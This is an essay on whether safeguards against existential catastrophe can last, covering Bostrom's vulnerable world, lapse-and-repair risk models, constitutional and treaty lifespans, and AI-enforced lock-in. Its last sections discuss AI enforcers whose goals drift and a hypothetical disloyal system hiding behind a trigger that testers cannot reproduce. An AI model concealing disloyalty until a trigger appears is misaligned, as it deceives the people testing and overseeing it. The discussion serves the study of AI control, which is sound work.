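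How much time remains is uncertain. Stone cites forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which give a median date of 2248 for the first human interstellar mission and a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2116. A commenter on the essay argued that superintelligent AI will almost certainly arrive first and will control whatever settlers do. Stone replied that the critical moment is when expansion becomes inevitable, which could come with the first mission, and that less advanced AI might advance spacecraft technology before superintelligence exists. But Stone concedes that later, faster ships could probably overtake the first settlers, so a single early launch need not be final.

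Ćirković's distinctions between kinds of settlement also make the deadline less strict. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, and years or decades to reach nearby stars, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires. They take millennia only across the whole galaxy. A new rule could therefore reach a Mars colony easily, although the colony might refuse to obey it.

The rules could still be changed later even if people must write them before departure. Aviel Parrack, who came to favour space governance despite fearing tyranny, suggests defining "catastrophe" and "tyranny" loosely enough that later cultures can amend the definitions. Stone imagines a central authority that sends out revisions like software updates. But whoever controlled the updates would have great power over every settlement, and distant systems would run on old rules for thousands of years.

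Stone would prefer to ban interstellar travel until people understand the dangers and know how to govern the settlers. Later people could lift this safeguard, but they might be unable to recall settlers. A ban would also give physicists time to study vacuum decay. Better measurements of the top quark, which may come in the early 2030s, could show whether the Standard Model, the leading theory of particle physics, predicts a metastable vacuum. Further theoretical work should show whether tiny black holes could trigger the decay. But the ban would have to bind everyone able to launch a ship for as long as it was needed, and a single group that left in secret could start the expansion it was meant to prevent.

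## Does lasting safety require rules that cannot be changed?

A ban on interstellar travel protects people only while somebody enforces it. Some other safeguards keep working after everyone has forgotten them, so they can provide lasting safety without a permanent rule. The argument that keeping risk low requires fixed rules therefore applies only to dangers that people must keep suppressing.

### Eradicated or merely suppressed

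Public health specialists draw this distinction. In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Walter Dowdle defines *elimination* as cutting new cases of an infection to zero in one region, where people must keep up control measures to prevent its return. *Eradication* is a permanent reduction to zero worldwide, after which those measures can stop. His examples are measles for elimination and smallpox for eradication.

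Widespread vaccination had kept the United States free of continuous measles transmission since 2000, as CP24 reported in *After 26 years, the U.S. has lost its measles elimination status* (2026). In November 2026, the United States and Mexico officially lost their measles-elimination status. According to PBS News' *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status* (2026), the virus had spread in the United States at the highest rate in more than 30 years, mostly among unvaccinated people. A safeguard like vaccination can lapse without anyone repealing it, because people can stop getting vaccinated. Similarly, an unamendable law would not help if officials stopped carrying it out.

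Eradication avoids this problem, but it is rarely possible. Dowdle notes that campaigns to eradicate malaria, yellow fever and yaws failed, and that in 1993 a task force assessed more than 80 diseases and judged only six eradicable. Eradication is much easier if the germ can survive only in people. Dangerous technology also survives in human knowledge. If governments dismantled every nuclear warhead, physicists would still know how to build one. Even smallpox needs some guarding, since laboratories still hold the virus and most people alive today have never had the vaccine.

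The other kind of safeguard that needs no enforcement is a defence that beats every attack. If a cheap drug cured every possible infection, nobody would have to police laboratories for dangerous viruses. People would still have to make the drug, but they would do so for their own sake, and no country would gain by secretly giving it up. A ban on a weapon that anyone could build does need enforcement, because some people will always want to break it.

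Michael Nielsen observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. So people can sometimes remove a danger without a prohibition, by changing the conditions that make it dangerous.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Endless enforcement is necessary only if some dangers have no such remedy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom supposes that his urn of inventions contains at least one "black ball", or civilisation-destroying technology. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features:

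- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so his hypothesis could be true without any threat to humanity's long-term survival. The case for permanent safeguards depends on a stricter version he also mentions, which concerns existential catastrophe.

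Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. If a government had closed physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess why, and no government could have confiscated every piece of glass. Bostrom expects that people who wanted revenge or ransom, or who only wanted to see what would happen, would have destroyed many cities.

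He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out, so that each side hurries to strike first | Global governance |
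| 2b | A great many people each gain from an act that does slight harm, and the harms add up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| 0 | People go ahead in good faith with a technology that has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter | More caution before the first use |

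Bostrom considers four general responses and finds two of them weak. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, and giving up a few dangerous lines of research would mostly delay the danger. Changing people's motives might work on a handful of governments, but it would do little against easy mass destruction. He guesses that halving the number of willing attackers, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut that risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. If the number is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between one and a million, halving the willing attackers would prevent the destruction in only about 5 percent of cases.

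That leaves Bostrom's two general remedies. *Preventive policing* would have to stop any individual or small group from causing a catastrophe, including people whom no punishment deters. In an extreme version, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would analyze the recordings, and officers would step in when it detected something suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. *Global governance* would have to make states cooperate even when they had strong reasons to cheat. Some dangers need both remedies, because if one person could release a virus that killed billions, a single state that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of such powers, which he thinks are well known, and he leaves open whether the remedies would be worth the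 dangers.

He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. On the rival view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, it is extremely unlikely that any set of inventions will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under present institutions. To show how hard it could be to tell the two worlds apart, Nielsen imagines a planet with magnesium sands and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, whose inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, they could set the sands alight, and the burning metal would draw more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide until everything was gone.

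In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes two remedies that he thinks Bostrom neglected. One is to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify those that would destroy civilisation and avoid developing them. The other is to resist totalitarianism, which he believes produces many of the people who would want to destroy civilisation. His evidence is largely a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. The map is a better idea, but somebody would still have to stop people from developing the dangerous technologies it identified, and it might also draw attention to them. Nielsen recounts how the weapons designer Ted Taylor hinted in an interview that a crude atomic bomb could be very simple, and another physicist who read it worked out the design.

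The case for permanence depends mostly on how long a vulnerability lasts. Bostrom says a vulnerability closes when people can afford an adequate defence or lose the ability to do the damage. If no defence is possible, which he thinks may be true of nuclear weapons, the world becomes permanently vulnerable and the safeguard has to last as long as the technology does. But Bostrom asks only for a standing capacity to police and govern, so someone could accept his whole argument and still let every generation vote on how to use that capacity.

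### Why one lapse might be enough

The first argument for permanent safeguards is that a generation that dismantled its protections could leave its successors no time to rebuild them. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result, and a popular blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The world might then have hours or days to respond, while a monitoring system takes years to build and an international agreement can take decades. The Cold War superpowers achieved only limited disarmament, even though they knew that they might annihilate each other.

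In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that many groups would agree that certain outcomes must not happen even once, such as the use of weapons able to bring down civilisation. By contrast, if a country abolished speed limits for a generation, more people would die on its roads, but it could then bring the limits back. If a generation lifted a ban on publishing the recipe for a virus that could kill everyone, later generations could restore the ban but could not make the recipe secret again, so even a temporary repeal may permanently defeat the ban's purpose.

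The chance of repeal also compounds over generations, as does the risk of a failed handover between them. If each generation has a 1 percent chance of repealing a ban, the ban has only a 1.8 percent chance of surviving 400 generations, or about 10,000 years. A generation could be tempted to repeal a ban that works because there are no disasters to remind people why they have it. A government that suspects its rivals of cheating may also want to cheat first. Defenders of entrenchment conclude that it must be impossible for any generation to repeal the rule.

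The argument is strongest when the catastrophe is a permanent tyranny. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if each year carries a fixed chance of the world entering a state it cannot leave, it will eventually enter one. A society that has made all the bad states of this kind permanently unlikely must already have made some feature of itself stable. For example, if a constitution forbids anyone to set up a government that nobody can remove, but a majority can repeal that clause, some majority eventually may, and the people who come after it will have no say. So even people who only want to keep later generations free seem to need one rule that later generations cannot abolish.

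A permanent rule could be quite narrow. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It would fix how people may change the rules and leave nearly everything else open to change.

The argument for making weapons bans unchangeable is weakest where it assumes that the chance of repeal stays constant. If that chance started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each generation, like the risk in Ord's example, the ban would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever without anyone entrenching it. Finnveden and colleagues themselves think a society could become more stable gradually, lasting first for a few decades and later for centuries. Repeal also leads to catastrophe only if somebody then builds the weapon and uses it, and people may change their minds before that happens.

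### A safeguard that lapses and returns

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much the time between a safeguard's lapse and its restoration matters. In the model, a safeguard has a 1 percent chance of lapsing in each century, and once it has lapsed, people have a 50 percent chance per century of restoring it. The risk of existential catastrophe is 10 percent per century while the safeguard is down and zero while it works.

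On average, the safeguard works for 100 centuries and then lapses for two. It is therefore down about 2 percent of the time, and 2 percent of 10 percent is a long-run risk of roughly 0.2 percent per century. The average wait for a catastrophe is about 500 centuries, or 50,000 years, compared with 1,000 years if there were no safeguard at all. (Following the chances century by century gives about 560 centuries, because a catastrophe cuts some lapses short.)

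When lapses are rare, the long-run risk per century is roughly the chance of a lapse per century, multiplied by its average length in centuries and by the risk per century while it lasts. Halving the length of lapses therefore helps about as much as halving their frequency. The table gives the long-run risk per century and the average wait for a catastrophe, assuming the danger is spread evenly over each lapse.

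| Chance of a lapse per century | Lapses last 200 years on average | 10 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% (6,000 years) | 0.1% (100,000 years) | 0.01% (1 million years) |
| 1% | 0.2% (50,000 years) | 0.01% (1 million years) | 0.001% (10 million years) |
| 0.1% | 0.02% (500,000 years) | 0.001% (10 million years) | 0.0001% (100 million years) |

If a safeguard lapses once in 10,000 years and people always restore it within about a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million years is about 90 percent. For the same chance over a billion years, they would have to restore it within about nine hours. If each lapse lasted two centuries, meeting the billion-year target would require the chance of a lapse to be about one in 19 million per century.

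Engineers use the same principle. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) calculates the reliability of a space habitat with two independent units, each of which fails about once in ten years. The habitat loses a vital function only if one unit fails while the other is under repair. Cutting the repair time from seven days to one lowers the annual chance of such a loss from about 3.8 in 10,000 to about 0.5 in 10,000. The target is a 99 percent chance of getting through a century, which allows an annual chance of about 1 in 10,000. Faster repair therefore meets the target without more reliable units, provided that nothing disables both at once.

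Overlapping safeguards would help in the same way. If two independent safeguards were each down 2 percent of the time, both would be down about 0.04 percent of the time, and the average wait for a catastrophe would grow to 2.6 million years. Bostrom suggests building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. This would shorten lapses, though he admits it would also make oppression easier.

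Entrenchment mainly makes a lapse less likely, and it could make lapses longer. Suppose a treaty that cannot be amended has only a one in 10,000 chance of collapsing in any century, but nobody can rebuild it afterwards. The average wait for a catastrophe is then about a million years. An ordinary treaty that collapsed a hundred times as often would do equally well if governments renewed it within ten years.

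Two of the model's assumptions favor repair. The first is that lapses are unrelated to the level of danger, though governments may be most likely to abandon a safeguard during a war or an arms race, when the risk is highest. The second is that people can reverse every lapse. If one lapse in a hundred were irreversible, the risk could not fall below about one in 10,000 per century, however quickly people repaired the rest.

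Existential security is compatible with occasional lapses. Aird notes in *What is existential security* that the risk can sometimes rise as long as it declines overall.

### When only a fixed rule will do

The arithmetic of cumulative risk shows that the danger has to stay low for a very long time. Entrenchment is one way to keep it low, and the others include eradicating the danger, finding a defence, restoring lapsed safeguards quickly and overlapping several of them. For entrenchment to be the only way, all of these conditions have to hold:

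1. **The danger never goes away.** Nobody finds a defence or a way to eradicate it, and neither wealth nor wisdom reduces it enough.
2. **One lapse is enough.** Catastrophe comes faster than people can restore the safeguard, or the lapse does something that nobody can undo. The long-run risk is then simply the chance of a lapse.
3. **People who are free to abandon the safeguard will do so too often.** If a single lapse is fatal, a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years requires the chance of a lapse to stay below about one in 95,000 per century.
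4. **Backups would fail together.** Otherwise several revisable safeguards could cover for one another.
5. **Entrenchment works.** It has to prevent neglect and evasion as well as formal repeal, and it must not create as much danger as it removes, for instance by giving a future tyrant the means of enforcement.

The clearest candidate for a permanent ban is a virus that one person could make from common materials and that no vaccine or filter could stop. Nuclear weapons would be a poor candidate, because a state that broke the ban would need time to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and others could probably respond in that time.

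The third condition depends on how long real safeguards last when people are free to drop them. The model's 1 percent chance per century of losing a safeguard implies an average life of 10,000 years, whereas the elimination of measles in the United States lasted 26 years.

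## How long have protective institutions lasted so far?

National constitutions offer a much larger sample than the single case of measles control in one country. People meant these rules to last, and most have clear start and end dates.

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traces the constitutions of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. It counts a constitution as ended when a government suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. Of 792 constitutions, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. The average life was 17 years. The paper estimates that half end by age 18 and 19 percent last to 50. The resulting book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by the same three authors, puts the typical life at 19 years.

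If a constitution faced the same risk every year and lasted 19 years on average, its chance of reaching 100 would be e^(−100/19), or about 0.5 percent. The real odds are somewhat better because the risk changes with age. According to a book passage in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the risk of replacement peaks at about age 15 and then falls steadily until at least age 50. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) counts 37 constitutions from 1789 to 1814, of which three (8 percent) lasted more than a century: the American, Swedish and Norwegian ones. Constitutions lasted 21 years on average up to the First World War and have lasted only 12 since.

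### Lasting documents and lasting rules

Ease of amendment was one of the strongest predictors of how long a constitution lasted. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Their explanation is that a leader who finds the constitution in the way will amend it if that is easy, and may discard it if not. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have kept President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade any amendment for ten years, and Bolivia had a new constitution by 1831.

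The American constitution is the oldest national constitution still in force, yet it is very hard to amend. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, treat it as an outlier and compare it to Jeanne Calment, who smoked until she was 117 and lived to 122. American judges have also reinterpreted the text, which partly makes up for the difficulty of amendment. A more serious problem for the link between flexibility and endurance is that formal amendment rules may be a poor measure of flexibility. Ginsburg and Melton (2015) tested 790 constitutions and found that the written rules did not reliably predict how often countries amended them.

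Even if flexible constitutions last longer, their rules may not. Norway has amended its constitution 316 times since 1814. The amendments turned a monarchy into a parliamentary system, gave all adults the vote and, in 1851, admitted Jews, whom the original text had barred from the country. These were good changes, but if governments amended a treaty against engineered viruses as freely, it might remain in force and no longer ban the viruses.

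A rule can also outlive the document that contains it. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions with the ones they replaced across 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53. The 19-year figure probably understates how long many individual rules last.

### Do states grow fragile with age?

States generally last longer than their constitutions. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues studied 324 premodern states using methods that demographers apply to human deaths. The risk of a state ending rose steeply over about the first two centuries of its existence and then levelled off, which allowed a few to last for millennia. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), Chi Xu, one of the researchers, says that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years. Tim Lenton, another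 of the researchers, says there that societies outlasted their crises only by reinventing themselves.

Lapses could also get longer as institutions age. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes the Pueblo farming societies of the American Southwest, which went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and recovered more slowly each time. A safeguard that followed this pattern would provide less protection over time, even if it lapsed no more often.

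The evidence that states become more likely to end as they get older is weaker than the evidence that they end. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), an "end" may be a full collapse or only a coup that changed the dynasty. The dataset leaves out city-states and 30 polities whose dates or status were unclear, including Venice and the Papal States, which each lasted about eleven centuries. An earlier study of 42 empires found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. *The mortality of companies* reports the same pattern for publicly traded firms, half of which disappear within about ten years, mostly through mergers and acquisitions.

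Size doesn't seem to help states last longer. *Cliopatria*, a database of polities since 3400 BC, includes nearly 700 large ones that lasted at least 50 years. Most of these, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a world authority to guard humanity, although no state in the data ever governed the whole world without rivals.

### Treaties against catastrophe

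Few institutions exist mainly to prevent a global catastrophe, and hardly any are a century old. The most ambitious was never created. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mines onwards. The authority would inspect freely, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, ending a period of about four years in which only one country would have needed to disarm.

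Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and five that already had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But any member may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and in 2025 there were nine. The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit, since American security guarantees also gave allies a reason not to build their own weapons.

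The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no end date, but it has no inspectors. While the ban was in force, the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that looked after the treaty's official documents, ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Russia admitted this only in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections until the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

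New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal in which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep New START's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has little reason to accept limits, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks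 on nuclear risks* (2026), because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and did not commit to reducing their arsenals. An earlier gap between nuclear arms treaties lasted 14 months, from the expiry of New START's predecessor in December 2009 until New START took effect. New START's limits have now been gone for ten months, and negotiations on a successor have not begun.

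In these three cases, governments accepted permanent obligations where they could easily leave or cheat, and accepted strict inspection only for a fixed term. Three treaties are too few to establish a rule, but none imposed an obligation that was both permanent and enforceable, as an entrenched constraint must be.

### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication has needed much less upkeep. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Countries then stopped vaccinating the public, and the protection has held for 46 years.

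The eradication of smallpox still has weak points. In 1978 the virus infected a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed her. Official stocks remain in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and the WHO's member states have repeatedly put off destroying them. Destroying them would no longer be enough to prevent the virus's return. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by mail. The safeguard now depends partly on DNA companies screening their orders, which was not a concern in 1980. People who eradicate a danger can hardly foresee every way that later technology might bring it back.

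### The one field that plans for deep time

Nuclear regulators are the only officials who routinely write rules for periods of 10,000 years or more, and they assume that institutions will not last. The US Environmental Protection Agency's standard for highly radioactive waste (40 CFR Part 191) covers the 10,000 years after disposal. Releases must have less than a one in ten chance of exceeding set limits and less than a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times those limits.

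The rule tells operators to guard and maintain a site for as long as practicable. But when they calculate whether it will meet the limits, they may not count on active control for more than 100 years after disposal. The calculation must therefore account for the possibility that people unaware of the waste will drill into it. Operators must also mark the site, keep records, use both natural and engineered barriers, and choose a design that allows most of the waste to be removed for a reasonable time after disposal. For Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada that never opened, a separate rule extends the radiation limits to a million years.

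Finland is closest to putting such a plan into practice for spent reactor fuel. On 22 October 2026 its government gave the waste company Posiva the first operating licence for a permanent repository of this kind (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). The site, Onkalo, is on the island of Olkiluoto. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) describes a plan to place about 3,300 copper canisters 430 metres down in bedrock 1.9 billion years old and isolate the waste for at least 100,000 years.

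Disposal at Finland's permanent spent-fuel site has not begun. Posiva must first finish commissioning tests and the regulator must approve them, and in October there was no opening date, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026). By the end of November, Joule Post expected disposal to start in the first half of 2027. The licence runs until the end of 2070 (Demokraatti, *Posivalle vihreää valoa*, 2026), and Posiva will not seal the last tunnels until after the 2120s (Niño, *Finland has granted the world's first operating licence*, 2026). People will therefore have to run the site competently for about a century, roughly as long as Finland has been independent, before the rock can contain the waste without them.

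The plan for Finland's spent nuclear fuel repository allows for later reassessment. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator proposed a safety review within ten years and an updated long-term safety case once the repository is running.

Nuclear waste is unusually easy to safeguard permanently because it stays where people put it, it grows less radioactive, and hardly anyone gains from digging it up. Knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus is harder to safeguard because it can't be buried.

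### From decades to a million years

None of these records is long enough to support a claim of safety over a million years. The 792 constitutions lasted roughly 13,500 years in total. Even if none had failed, that record would be decent evidence only that the risk of failure was below about 1.7 percent per century, because a higher risk would give a perfect record less than a one-in-ten chance. The 324 premodern states lasted about 200 years each, or some 65,000 years in total, and a perfect record for them would lower the bound to about 0.36 percent per century. That is still more than 300 times the million-year limit of one in 95,000 per century for a safeguard whose first lapse is fatal.

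A single treaty gives much weaker evidence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years, but a treaty with a constant risk of failure and an average life of only 24 years would have a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long. If every constant rate of failure had seemed equally likely at the start, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would now have about a 5 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 years and a 0.006 percent chance of lasting another million.

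Long-lasting safeguards may still be possible despite these short records. Some institutions may have failure rates too low to detect in the time they have been observed, and a safeguard's function can pass to a successor, as it did from one arms treaty to the next in 2011. The institutions in these studies also depended on people, who died, lost interest or wanted more power. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove many of these causes of instability. If so, past failure rates would be a poor guide to how long an AI-enforced rule could last.

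## Could advanced AI keep a safeguard in place for millions of years?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that governments have fallen for reasons that advanced AI could remove. Foreign armies conquered some governments. Others fell because the ruler died and the successor had different aims, or because soldiers joined a revolt. New technology also changed what people valued, as farming did by favouring hierarchy. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and an army of AI systems that shared one goal would not age or mutiny.

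Removing only one of these causes might achieve little. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but Anders Sandberg calculated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. The case for AI-enforced permanence is that AI could remove nearly all of the causes at once.

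Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They ask what people could build with it, and mostly leave aside whether anyone would. Suppose most of the world's powers wanted a permanent ban on engineered viruses able to kill everyone. They would have to store the ban without loss, keep its enforcers faithful to it, and protect the enforcers from disasters and rivals.

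### Storing the rule

A written law cannot anticipate every case. The Bible, for example, does not contain enough of its writers' views for anyone to work out what they would have thought of gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a rule as a mind. An AI system could discuss the virus ban with its drafters, work through thousands of borderline cases with them, and answer questions about it from then on. If people learn to run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, the drafters could store copies of their own brains.

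Stored software decays as hardware fails, but errors in one copy can be corrected from the others. Suppose each stored bit, a 0 or a 1, has a 1 percent chance of flipping in a year. With three copies and a yearly majority vote, the bit is lost only if at least two copies flip in the same year, a chance of about 0.03 percent. With 11 copies the chance is about four in ten billion, and with 21 it is about three in 10^17. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate at least 25-fold. More efficient error-correcting codes can make a long message as reliable as desired while increasing its length only by a fixed factor.

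Errors can also build up during a long calculation. Computers can prevent this by performing each step several times on separate hardware and passing on the most common result. If a calculation has w steps, the number of repetitions needed to keep the overall error rate constant grows with log(w), so the total work grows with w × log(w). At the 1 percent error rate above, a calculation a thousand times longer would need only about four more repetitions of each step.

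As with Eubanks's hard drives, this works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would spread copies across the Earth and replace any that it lost. Formation Research accepts this part of the argument, but adds that nobody has worked on it explicitly since Finnveden and colleagues set it out. Error correction would also preserve any misunderstanding of the ban in the original system, however many copies there were.

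### Surviving disasters and rivals

Ord puts the natural risk to humanity at about one in 10,000 per century. An institution that faced the same risk would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. To last that long reliably, it would have to be more resilient than humanity, and Finnveden and colleagues think it could be. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger people mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills crops. AI systems could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared, and germs could not infect them.

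The argument that an institution could hold off rivals assumes it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It would have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, amassing comparable power, or settling space beyond its reach. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. Watching eight billion people at that price would cost several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and even at the slower rate, the cost would fall to about $400 a year per person after 30 years. Finnveden and colleagues expect that much less surveillance would be enough. Whether such an institution would be desirable is a separate question.

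Finnveden and colleagues' main doubt here is about cybersecurity, because one hack might cause damage everywhere in a highly centralised world. That doubt has become more pressing, since Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking abilities of any model Anthropic had released, according to its *System Card* (2026). Alien civilisations could also be stronger than the institution, but on the estimates that Finnveden and colleagues cite, humanity's descendants would probably not see one for billions of years.

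### Keeping the enforcers faithful

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but it does not stop the program's goals from changing as the program learns. An AI system enforcing the virus ban would have to keep up with biology. If its goals were spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, new knowledge might shift them. The meaning of "engineered viruses" in the ban would also become unclear if later biologists no longer distinguished living things from chemicals as the ban's drafters did.

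Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution keep an untouched copy of the original system and use it to check the others. The institution would often reset most working systems to a thoroughly tested state. Some jobs, such as research, need long experience, so less experienced copies would supervise the systems doing them and approve each new design.

Suppose that in the year 5000 a laboratory wants to release a virus that spreads from person to person and makes people immune to a disease. To decide whether the ban covers this release, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original system and give each the facts in a different order. If the verdicts depended on the order, the original rule would not settle the question. The institution could also show a fresh copy an accurate summary of what an experienced system now wanted. If the fresh copy saw that this would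 breach a rule it never wanted broken, the experienced system would probably have drifted.

The fresh copies would have to learn 3,000 years of biology before they could judge the case, and that learning might change them as well. A majority vote corrects random drift, but not a shift caused by an argument that changes every copy's judgment in the same way. Comparing the experienced system with less informed copies could reveal such a shift, but could not always show whether the experienced system had gone wrong or had learned something the drafters would have accepted. If doubt remained, the institution could choose whichever option was clearly not catastrophic and keep its systems from encountering the argument that caused the shift. In the extreme, it could stop philosophical and technological progress altogether, which would be a large sacrifice for stability.

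The institution would also test its systems in simulated emergencies, but some tests would be impossible to build. For example, a disloyal system could behave well until it saw the two prime factors of some enormous number. The system could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but they are so hard to find that testers could not produce them. Testers would have to find the disloyalty by examining the system's internal workings. Frequent resetting and testing might also harm the AI systems if they are conscious.

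### How confident are Finnveden and colleagues?

They regard the arguments about storage, disasters and rivals as solid. They are less sure that the enforcers would stay faithful. They know of no convincing objection, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, since a society could last that long without changing at all. Lasting billions of years would require space travel, and so some new technology.

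They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens interfere, and that it deserves a probability of at least 20 percent. This is far more than the one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety that Ord thought would be enough for Bostrom's argument. But it is the chance that a determined civilisation with AGI could build something so stable, and the chance that people will build it and that it will enforce something worth enforcing is lower.

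### Constitutions and treaties

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill combines these methods into an AI-enforced constitution. He compares reloading the original system to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution, whereas today's judges can only interpret its text.

In MacAskill's picture, one country could entrench its own constitution, or two countries could entrench a treaty, without a single world power. Each treaty partner would give its military and police AI systems the goal of upholding the treaty and check that the other had done the same. To check, they would need to read a system's goals from its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. MacAskill thinks future advances in interpretability, the study of AI systems' internal workings, could make this possible in principle. Finnveden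 and colleagues likewise suggest that such systems could help countries make promises they cannot later break.

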